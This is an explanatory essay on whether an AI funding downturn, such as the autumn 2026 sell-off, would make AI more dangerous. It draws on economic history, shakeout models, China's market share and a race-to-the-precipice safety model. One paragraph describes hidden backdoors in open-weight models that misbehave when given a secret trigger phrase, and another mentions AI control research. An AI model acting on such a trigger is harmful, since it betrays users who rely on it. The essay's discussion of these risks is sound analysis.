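# Whether AI Becomes More Dangerous and Less Predictable After a Downturn

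## What an AI downturn is and what is claimed about its aftermath

An AI downturn is a large and lasting fall in funding for artificial intelligence. This funding comes from investors who buy shares in AI companies, lenders who buy their bonds, governments that pay for research, and big technology companies that spend their own earnings on chips and data centres. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make a combined $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI.

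Most writing about a possible collapse concerns the wider economy. The economist Paul Krugman, for example, argued in November 2026 that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, and that unemployment would stay high for several years. A less familiar argument, about the technology itself, is that AI would survive the crash, control of it would become more concentrated, and it would then develop in more dangerous and less predictable ways. This goes against the natural assumption that less money would slow progress and leave more time to prepare.

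### Three kinds of downturn

People use the word "crash" for at least three different events, and what follows depends on which of them has happened.

A price crash is a steep fall in the market value of AI companies. Share prices are guesses about future profits, so they can drop by a tenth in an afternoon while the companies keep running the same chips and employing the same researchers. An investment crash is a steep fall in actual spending on AI research, chips and data centres. It happens more slowly because companies order equipment and sign leases far ahead. For example, Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, as the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). An AI winter, which lasts longer than either crash, is a period of years in which both funding for AI and belief in it collapse.

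A crash in share prices can cause a crash in investment by making it more expensive to raise money. A company that builds data centres out of its own profits can ignore its share price for a while, but one that borrows or sells new shares cannot. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that in their latest quarter Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The other four drew on reserves or raised money. This doesn't prove they are in distress, but it makes their plans more vulnerable if investors lose confidence.

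AI has had two winters by the usual count. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980. Leading researchers had predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within a generation, and funders lost patience. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the military to funding basic research with a direct military use. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh survey of the field in 1973, after which the government ended support for AI at most universities. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that DARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for most American AI research, moved money out of robotics and ended a $3-million-a-year speech-recognition programme without funding the planned follow-on. The second winter, from 1987 to about 1993, followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human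 specialists. These programs proved brittle and costly to maintain, and cheaper general-purpose workstations wiped out the half-billion-dollar market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran many of them. Neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, still learned slowly and inaccurately. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988.

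The collapses known as AI winters were uneven. Total US federal spending on AI rose from $257 million to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council, because applied programmes grew while DARPA's basic research shrank. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh denies that the 1970s saw a general slump. He found that membership of the main American computing society's interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973, the year of Lighthill's survey, to about 3,500 by mid-1978. He accepts that the later winter happened, and thinks it lasted two decades. Membership measures interest, not money, so there could still have been real cuts at the big laboratories in the 1970s. But his count shows that a few important funders can withdraw from a field while it keeps growing.

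In 2023, AI governance researcher Erich Grunewald defined an AI winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. He reasoned that fading excitement alone should not count. Public interest in self-driving cars, for example, clearly declined after years of missed promises, yet companies developing them raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the average for the preceding decade. Grunewald estimated a 5% probability of such a winter by 2030.

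His test measures the fall from the previous level of spending. Because spending has grown so fast, a downturn severe enough to count as a winter could still leave AI with more money than it had two years earlier, when nobody thought it was short of funds. If the four companies in Fitzgerald's count cut their 2026 spending in half, they would still spend around $365 billion a year, compared with roughly $250 billion in 2024. Capital spending by four companies is only a stand-in for global AI investment, but the same arithmetic applies to any field that has grown this fast.

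### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index made up largely of technology companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026, and investors began selling soon afterwards. One of the worst days was November 5, two days after US midterm elections in which voters backed candidates and ballot measures opposed to new data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the index was down 5.2% by midday, a loss of more than $3 trillion in market value. Later that month it lost more than $4 trillion in one week, according to Mint (2026).

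By November 25 the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, had briefly fallen 20% below its October record, the usual threshold for a bear market. Chip makers did much worse, with the Philadelphia index of chip shares more than 43% below its June peak, CNA (2026) reported. A rally followed, then another drop. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on December 4, about 13% below the year's high given in finanzen.at's *Börse New York in Grün* (2026) but still about 3% above its level a year earlier.

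Lenders also became worried. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI and has borrowed heavily to build its data centres. By late November, the yield on its bonds due in 2031 had reached almost 18%. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, and it rises when the price falls. A company that has to take on new debt at that rate will struggle to fund construction. CNA noted that the cost of insuring against default also hit records for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX. Alphabet's record, however, signals far less danger than CoreWeave's yield does.

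Investors were also reacting to proposed US tariffs, rising inflation and expected increases in interest rates, so some of the selling had little to do with the prospects of AI. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 7.8% on December 4 after a report that it would miss a filing deadline. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips.

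Investors did not abandon every AI company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold its first public shares at $83 and began trading on November 19. The shares fell to $73.85 on November 25. They then climbed to $122.18 on December 3, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They gained another 4% the next day, while most technology shares fell on news from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months at an annual rate of about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, took the two results together to mean that demand was probably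 shifting between companies rather than collapsing.

Spending and many suppliers' earnings kept rising throughout. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. Dell, which makes servers for AI, raised its forecasts for annual revenue and profit for the third time in 2026, but its shares still fell. Developers also kept producing stronger models, including GPT-6.2, whose cool reception shows that a more capable model does not necessarily bring its maker more income.

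So far, the share prices of chip makers and companies that rent out computing power have crashed, while technology shares as a whole have fallen less sharply. Investment has not crashed, and the episode is far from meeting Grunewald's test for an AI winter.

That verdict could change, because spending figures lag behind prices. The third-quarter numbers cover July to September, before the record high, and the companies gave most of their guidance in October, before the worst of the selling. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre builders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The companies themselves still plan to spend more. According to UDN, Alphabet expects its spending to rise markedly in 2027 and Microsoft expects further increases in early 2027, while Oracle foresees a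 peak across its 2027 and 2028 financial years and a decline in 2029. Dan Ives, a normally optimistic analyst, told investors after the elections that spending by the big companies should still exceed $1 trillion in 2027, with much slower growth into 2028. Slower growth would hurt anyone who had bet on the old pace, but spending would still be rising.

### The argument, step by step

No author has set out the whole case that a downturn would make AI more dangerous and less predictable. The version below is a reconstruction from forum posts, policy papers, economic history and evolutionary theory. Some people who accept one part of it would reject another.

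1. A downturn removes money, not the technology.
2. The survivors inherit cheaper resources and face less competition.
3. The pressures on the survivors differ from those of the boom, and they favour uses and designs that nobody planned.
4. Attention from outside the industry weakens.
5. So, in the long run, danger rises and foresight falls.

The opening claim is the easiest to defend. A trained model is a file of numbers, and bankruptcy does not erase it. Chips and published methods also remain, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to copy) still has it when its maker is gone. The second AI winter is a rough precedent. US patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, a period that included the winter, though the National Research Council attributes part of the rise to changes in patent rules. However, today's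 strongest models are expensive to run as well as to train, so a model could survive as a file but go unused because nobody can afford to run it.

Cheaper resources would allow the survivors to keep building. When a heavily indebted company fails, its creditors sell its data centres for whatever they will fetch, and the buyer gets computing power without paying the full cost of construction. Engineers also become available to hire. Reduced competition supports the argument less clearly, because it could either increase or reduce the danger. A company with few rivals has fewer people checking its claims and fewer customers able to leave. It can also hold back a model it doesn't trust, which is hard to do when a competitor will release something similar next month.

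The argument depends mostly on the claim about pressures. During a boom, a company can survive on investors' money, so it builds what impresses investors. Afterwards, it has to build what customers will pay for or what costs little to run. These are selection pressures in the biological sense, meaning conditions that make some variants survive or get copied more than others. If models that keep users talking earn more than models that finish a task quickly, then after enough rounds of product decisions the surviving models will be good at keeping users talking, even if nobody set that as a goal.

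But the pressures of a downturn can differ from those of a boom without being worse. A boom also creates dangerous pressures, above all the pressure to release powerful systems before rivals do. The conclusion that AI becomes more dangerous after a downturn requires showing that a struggling industry selects for more dangerous things than a racing one, which is much harder than showing that the pressures differ.

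The claim about attention also has some historical support. The National Research Council observed that by the late 1990s, AI's major commercial successes were mostly hidden from view because engineers had embedded them in larger software systems. Journalists and politicians also tend to lose interest in a field when money leaves it. The autumn of 2026 does not fit this pattern yet, since the elections that helped set off the selling also raised the prospect of closer regulation of AI. A fall in prices that the public is watching may have quite different effects from a gradual loss of attention.

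The conclusion combines two claims, that AI becomes more dangerous after a downturn and that it becomes less predictable. "Danger" means the expected harm from AI systems, counting both its likelihood and its severity. "Foresight" means the ability of informed outsiders to predict, some years ahead, what the systems will be able to do and how people will use them. A technology can grow more dangerous while becoming easier to predict, as happens when an industry settles on one design and keeps enlarging it. It can also become unpredictable and stay harmless, so evidence for one claim should not automatically count as evidence for the other.

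### More dangerous than what?

The claim that AI becomes "more dangerous" after a downturn could mean more dangerous than it was at the time of the crash, or more dangerous than it would have been at the same later date had the boom continued.

An example with invented numbers shows that the argument can be right or wrong depending on the baseline. Suppose a crash comes in 2027, when the annual chance of an AI system causing a major disaster is 1 in 1,000. Ten years later, after a slump and a recovery, the chance is 3 in 1,000, but it would have been 5 in 1,000 had the boom continued. The danger has tripled since the crash, but it is two-fifths lower than it would have been without the crash, so the argument holds only on the first comparison. If the boom would instead have funded enough safety research to bring the 2037 figure down to 2 in 1,000, the argument holds on both.

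The comparison with the moment of the crash is easier to establish, so it proves less. If AI improves at all over ten years, the later systems will be able to do more harm than the earlier ones, even if the downturn contributed nothing. This comparison can correct the complacent idea that a crash would end the problem. But anyone deciding whether to hope for a downturn or prevent one needs the comparison with the boom. Grunewald was thinking of that comparison when he wrote in 2023 that he would be relieved by an AI winter, because he thought humanity completely unprepared for AI powerful enough to transform society. His view is the opposite of the conclusion above, yet he could accept that AI in the 2030s will be more dangerous than AI today without changing his mind.

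Comparing the two histories in the same year can be misleading. If a crash delays AI by five years, the systems of 2037 will resemble those the boom would have produced in 2032, and they may be safer only because they are weaker. When the stronger systems arrive later, whether people used the extra five years well or stopped paying attention will matter more than the state of things in 2037. Someone who cares about the whole course of AI would therefore want to compare the two histories at the same level of capability as well as in the same year.

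Researchers will eventually be able to compare AI after a downturn with AI at the moment of the crash, but they can't observe how AI would have developed if the boom had continued. Evidence for that second comparison has to be indirect, drawn from earlier busts in AI and other industries and from what is known about how companies behave when money is short.

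## Which companies and models survive a downturn

An industry can lose most of its companies without a downturn. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001), the economist Steven Klepper counted 272 American car makers in 1909 and 9 in 1941, even though the market for cars had grown robustly. Ford and General Motors accounted for 38% of the industry's output in 1911, and after 1930 they and Chrysler accounted for more than 80%.

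Economists call this kind of collapse in the number of companies a shakeout. AI may be heading for one whatever happens to investment, so a downturn's effect is only the consolidation it adds or brings forward.

### How a shakeout works

Klepper's explanation, first published in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996), is that research pays better for big companies. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of making a car by $1. A company that sells 100,000 cars a year saves $100,000 a year, while one that sells 1,000 saves $1,000. The bigger company can justify spending far more on research, and the savings help it grow further.

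In his model, a company's average cost is c − a·g(r) + ε. The whole industry shares the cost c. Spending r on research lowers a company's average cost by a·g(r), where a measures how good the company is at research and g rises more and more slowly with spending. The term ε represents bad luck and is never below zero. Rivals copy every improvement after one period, so a company has to keep doing research to stay ahead. Fast growth is expensive, so early entrants stay bigger than equally able latecomers.

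At first the price, p, is well above the cost, c, and even a mediocre company can enter at a profit. As companies expand, the gap between p and c shrinks. Newcomers need to be increasingly good at research to make money, and entry stops when even the best cannot. The gap keeps shrinking after that. A company closes when its bad luck exceeds its margin (ε > p − c + a·g(r)). Late entrants that are poor at research have the thinnest margins, so they tend to close first.

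The record of American car makers fits this well. Eighty-two companies entered in 1907, the busiest year, but only 15 entered between 1923 and 1966. Early and late entrants survived at similar rates for about their first seven years, and after that the early ones did better. Klepper counted this against theories that blame a shakeout on a single event, because those theories imply that early entrants have an advantage when young and lose it later. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* offers such a theory for American tyre makers, tracing the many closures of the 1920s to the invention in 1916 of the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine. An AI shakeout could also begin with one invention that some laboratories fail to match, regardless of what investors are doing.

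Companies can also fail because they backed the wrong kind of product. In *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, Utterback describes a theory he developed with William Abernathy in the 1970s. In an industry's early, "fluid" phase, producers sell very different things because nobody is sure what customers want. Then a dominant design emerges, such as the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators or the standard diesel locomotive. Producers start to compete on price, which favours large specialised factories that are costly to change. The number of producers begins to fall, often leaving a few companies with stable market shares.

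Whether AI already has a dominant design depends on which evidence one uses. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Yet companies are still entering the industry. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Judged by entry alone, AI looks more like the car industry before 1909 than after it. *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs* (2005), a review of evidence from other industries, found that researchers disagree about what causes dominant designs and whether the idea applies to whole products or to their parts.

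A downturn could enter Klepper's model in two ways. Customers might pay less, which would reduce every company's margin at once, or capital might become unexpectedly scarce, which Klepper lists as an example of bad luck. Late and weak entrants are the most exposed either way, so in the model a downturn mostly speeds up failures that were coming anyway.

### Who has the money to wait

The companies in Klepper's model leave the industry as soon as they cannot cover their costs. AI companies can lose money for years if somebody else covers the losses, so their survival in a downturn also depends on who funds them.

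Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for AI with revenue from advertising, software and retail. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent billions of dollars and kept operating by raising more from investors, according to a 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion. Bankruptcies at other companies might not help smaller rivals catch up. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that a glut of cheap used chips would leave the technology giants dominant, because they can easily afford the newest ones.

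Income from other businesses protects a company better than it protects the company's AI laboratory. A parent whose main business is in trouble can close an AI project that an independent firm would have fought to save. Forristal's *The AI graveyard* (2026) quotes S&P Global figures showing that companies eventually abandon about 42% of the AI initiatives they start. Companies that depend on investors can also survive a downturn. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan, quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), said that markets were beginning to distinguish between companies, business models and ways of raising money. A company whose shares rise during a sell-off, as Anthropic's did in early December, can sell more of them before it runs out of money.

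State support can also help companies and models survive. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to a bust because its policy and investment aim to put AI to work in factories, logistics and public services. She still expected a bust to "deflate some froth on both sides". But officials can change their minds about funding AI, as they did in both AI winters.

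Some companies are spending their investors' money on a price war. Persuasion reports that US developers offered discounts of up to 75% in the summer of 2026, and calls this a bet that the survivors will dominate the market and collect monopoly profits, as Google did in internet search. A crash would favour whichever company could fund its losses longest. But the bet fails if customers can switch to another supplier once prices rise again, and open-weight models let them do so, because anyone with suitable chips can run one and sell access to it. More than 40 providers offer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, a Chinese model, and compete on price, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

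Free open-weight models hold down the price of closed models only while they are nearly as good. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which summarises a 2026 report by Mozilla, puts the best open-weight model at 57 on a widely used index of ability and the best closed model at 61. If a downturn stopped the funding of new open models, the old ones would remain free but fall further behind, and a surviving monopolist could then charge more.

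### What happens to a failed company's models

Only about 6% of American car makers left the industry by merging with or selling to another car maker. Most consolidation came from companies closing while others grew. In AI, large companies have often taken the parts of a weak firm that they wanted. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.ai, a chatbot company, and rehire its founders. Character.ai carried on without them and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Forristal reports that Disney opened the bidding in the sale with $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property. HP bought most of the assets of Humane, which made a wearable AI pin, for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in.

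Deals like Google's concentrate researchers and technology before a company fails, so a count of bankruptcies understates how far an industry has consolidated. Large companies can also copy a product instead of buying its maker. Relay, which automated office tasks, closed in August 2026, before the autumn sell-off. OpenAI, Google and others had built similar features into their own products.

When a developer fails, its closed model goes to whoever buys it, and the new owner can improve it, resell it or switch it off. If DeepSeek went bankrupt, the 40-odd providers could continue to sell access to its open-weight model, but DeepSeek's own work on it, including repairs and new versions, would end. A downturn therefore removes closed models more easily than open ones, and may leave many people using a model that nobody is responsible for.

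### Would China gain?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) contains the most detailed projection of who would benefit from a crash. It assumes that language models are reaching a plateau and that investors would lose faith in them as a result. Short of money, US companies would shrink, raise their prices and retreat to premium customers and defence contracts. Chinese developers, backed by state and private funding, would offer cheaper open models to everyone else, especially in developing countries. As customers built more systems on those models, switching would become harder, until Chinese AI became the standard across much of the world.

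Developers released stronger models throughout 2026, so the plateau did not happen. Prices did not follow the projection either. Many business customers' bills rose early in the year, when US developers began charging by use, but the summer discounts came within months. In October, Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) described a wave of cheaper American offerings.

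Chinese developers gained market share. Dong-A Ilbo reports that in the second week of October their models received about 48% of requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many companies' models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%. DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents to process a million tokens of input, or about 750,000 English words, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

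Chinese models took the lead in call volume on OpenRouter without a crash. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they had led for 30 consecutive weeks by November 22, so their lead began around the start of May, five months before technology shares peaked. A downturn could explain only any further gains.

OpenRouter is also an imperfect measure of world share. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's figures leave out companies' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps. OpenRouter's users can also switch models easily. In November 2025 only one of the nine most used models was Chinese, and a year later six were. A lead gained that quickly could also be lost quickly, so it is poor evidence for the lasting dependence that Chatham House expects.

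Heavy use has also brought in little money. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimates that over four weeks in March and April, six Chinese developers processed about 52% of the tokens but accounted for about 22% of the spending, while Anthropic processed 12% and accounted for 46%. In Klepper's model, size helps because sales pay for research. A company that gives its AI model away gets much of the use but not the sales that would pay for research. Several of the Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, can draw on income from other businesses, but the rest would need patient investors or state funding.

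A crash could still help Chinese models. If American companies lost the investors who pay for their discounts, they might have to raise prices after all. The projection would then come true, but later and for a different reason. The investor Zhang Qian, quoted in World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠*, said that foreign AI companies were already adopting Chinese open models to rely less on closed American ones.

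Chatham House warns that countries dependent on Chinese AI could face espionage, hidden backdoors and kill switches. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, and the maker cannot turn the model off. But this doesn't protect the company from a backdoor, because if someone has trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, every copy will have the same hidden behaviour.

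### Fewer rivals and the race to be first

If several companies want to build a powerful AI first, each has a reason to skip precautions that would slow it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically and shows when having fewer competitors would make the world safer.

In the model, n teams race to build the first true AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

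When e and μ are both 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, five teams that have all chosen a safety level of 0.2 have no reason to change it. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win has a 0.2 chance of ending well, so this adds about 0.002 to the team's chance of winning without a disaster. But the team would have won a fifth of the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which subtracts 0.002. The two effects cancel, so all five teams stay at 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%.

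With two teams at the same safety level, the gain from cutting corners is still 0.002. But each team would already win half the time, so the loss is 0.005. Both do better by being more careful, so they settle at a safety level of 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. A team with few rivals takes more care because it is more likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong.

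The benefit of having fewer teams depends on the other assumptions. These figures come from the paper's formulas:

| What teams know | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Disaster risk, 2 teams | Disaster risk, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own capability | 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |

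In the last row, the extra teams make a disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race. The risk also depends on μ, which is high when skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

A downturn could change these conditions as well as the number of teams. Three teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 33% risk when nobody knows anyone's capability and μ is 1. If a shakeout left only two teams but raised their enmity to 1, the risk would rise to 50%. It might also leave companies of similar strength, which would mean a lower μ. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 0.4 face the same 80% risk as the original five.

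The risk also depends on which companies fail. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level at its lead over the second team, divided by e. Suppose e is 1 and five teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so the risk is 90%. If the three weakest teams go bankrupt, the risk is still 90%. If the second team goes bankrupt instead, the lead becomes 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. Judging by Klepper's model, a shakeout mostly removes weak companies, whose failures reduce this risk the least. The case with public information is probably the closest to reality, because AI developers publish test scores and outsiders compare them constantly.

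All of this assumes that precautions slow a team down, which some testimony supports. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, argued that competition between developers could make safety harder to prioritise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world, so developers have a commercial reason to provide them. Character.ai's history lends this objection a little support. Families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, and the company named legal and regulatory pressure among the causes of its bankruptcy. But lawsuits punish harms that have already happened to identifiable people, so they give a company much less reason to guard against a disaster that has never occurred.

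### The dangers of having few survivors

With a single team, the race model gives no risk of disaster when e and μ are both 1. But the model treats any AI that works as a success, whatever its owner does with it, and leaves out the public's interests. A company with no serious rivals could decide who gets access to the most powerful systems, on what terms and for what purposes.

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics worry that deliberately slowing development at the largest companies could strengthen their hold just as others are trying to catch up. A downturn might do so more reliably, because challengers lose funding first. How much power the survivors gain depends on whether customers can leave. Open-weight models make leaving easier, as long as good new ones keep appearing.

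A second danger is that a single flaw could affect everything built on the same model. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per year of developing a serious fault. If users are split evenly among ten models that fail independently, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that at least one will fail, but almost no chance that all of them will. If everyone uses one model, the chance of a failure is 1%, but it would affect everyone. The expected number of people affected is the same in both cases. Relying on one model is worse if the damage grows faster than the number of people affected, as it would if hospitals, banks and software companies all lost the same tool and had no working substitute.

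Use on OpenRouter is already concentrated in one model. DonanımHaber reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 100 trillion tokens in one week in late November, more than the next nine models combined. More than 40 providers run it, which protects users if one provider fails, but a fault in the model would affect all of them.

Faults in open-weight models are also hard to remove. The maker of a closed model can replace it for everyone at once, while each provider of an open model decides when to update. That same week, the previous version of DeepSeek's model was still the third most used on OpenRouter, six weeks after its replacement came out. Users may have good reasons to stay with an older version, but they would also keep any flaws that DeepSeek had fixed in the new one.

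Consolidation can therefore reduce one danger and increase another, because they depend on different things. The danger from the race depends on how many developers are near the front, how close together they are and how much each would lose by coming second. If an early lead brings only a temporary advantage, enmity (e) in the race model is low. With e at 0.2, μ at 1 and no information about capability, even five teams take full precautions, so cutting them to two removes no risk. The danger from shared flaws depends on how many different models people use, not on how many companies sell them. A downturn that bankrupted a dozen small laboratories and moved their customers to one free model would barely change the race at the front but would make a shared failure more damaging.

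## How far a downturn slows AI progress, and whether the lost ground is regained quickly

The best reason to hope for a downturn is that AI progress is expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates last updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has risen only 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Most of the extra compute has therefore come from extra spending. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would raise compute about 1.5-fold a year, so it would double about a quarter as often as it has since 2020.

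Slower progress would leave more time for alignment research, which tries to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Governments would also have longer to write rules before stronger systems arrived. If the extra time reduces the danger, a downturn would make AI safer than a continued boom would.

### How much progress depends on money

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much less capable AI would be if compute growth slowed. It measures capability by "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

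In their model the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Researchers improve A by running experiments, and experiments also use compute. After a short adjustment, this gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. Compute counts twice, because it pays for larger training runs and for the experiments that make each run more efficient. If γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When the model also includes human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, the loss is about 45% instead of 50%.

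To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted the relationship between compute and time horizon well, explaining 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. But they tested only two families, and the largest models did slightly worse than the fitted line predicted. If that shortfall is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays than their model forecasts.

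Applied to Epoch AI's rates, the model implies that with level spending, the length of tasks AI agents can do would double about every 28 months instead of every 7. If agents can now do a one-day task, they could do a 35-day task after three more years of boom, but only a two-and-a-half-day one after three years of level spending. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's figures cover training compute, while the model uses all research compute.

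The paper's own forecast assumes a much milder slowdown, based on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows only after about 2028. Even so, agents that can do a one-month task with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents with an 80% success rate arrive seven years later than they would without the slowdown. The most demanding milestones are delayed longest because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow years.

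Compute may matter less than this. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better training data is the more likely explanation. But good data is also expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A lab that lost its funding would have to cut back on both data and compute.

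A bigger exception is AI that does AI research. Whitfill and his co-authors rule this out as a source of runaway progress by assuming that compute, not labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If they are wrong, AI systems might improve their own software, use the improvement to do more research, and keep accelerating progress on existing chips. In the usual models, this happens when the returns to research effort exceed 1, and Ho reports that published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. He also notes that some software improvements deliver their full benefit only at larger scales of compute, which could stop the acceleration. A downturn that began after AI systems had started to speed up their own development might delay progress very little.

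An investment crash would also take a while to slow AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so sites already under construction would keep opening after companies stopped planning new ones. The writer Benjamin Todd, replying to a reader of his newsletter, agreed that a lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he pointed out that past spending had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, and that new advances might attract more investment before the cuts took effect. A price crash would cause no delay if it left spending intact, and even an investment crash might cause little if it lasted only a year.

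### What the extra years would be worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects that spending on training runs cannot keep growing at its recent pace, even without a crash. He estimates that the largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3–5 million and that costs then rose about 300-fold in five years. Another rise of that size would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which technology companies could not afford. Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5-fold a year supports this, since it compounds to 525-fold over five years. If AI has not transformed the economy by about 2030, Kokotajlo expects progress to taper off, with the probability of transformative AI arriving spread over many later years.

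An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. Suppose transformative AI has a 15% chance of arriving in each year of the boom, but only 4% in each year after spending levels off. The chance that it has arrived would pass 50% in the fifth year at the higher rate and in the 17th year at the lower rate. A lasting downturn before 2030 would make the slower period start sooner.

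In a 2025 debate on the podcast Bankless, Kokotajlo said he would feel much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. Research would have longer to mature, both on alignment and on control, which looks for ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do. His opponent, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, agreed, though he expects AI to develop more slowly in any case.

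Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, welcomed the idea of a winter for similar reasons, even though he expected to lose his job in one. He estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, using a simple model of chips, algorithms and spending.

But the winter Grunewald had in mind would probably have had technical causes. He thought the most likely causes were that larger models would stop improving, that AI would still be unable to handle unfamiliar problems, or that developers would run out of good data. Each would be evidence that transformative AI is harder to build than people feared, whereas a crash caused by debt or interest rates would not be. Models were still improving during the sell-off of autumn 2026, so investors who left because of the debt could return as soon as the finances looked better.

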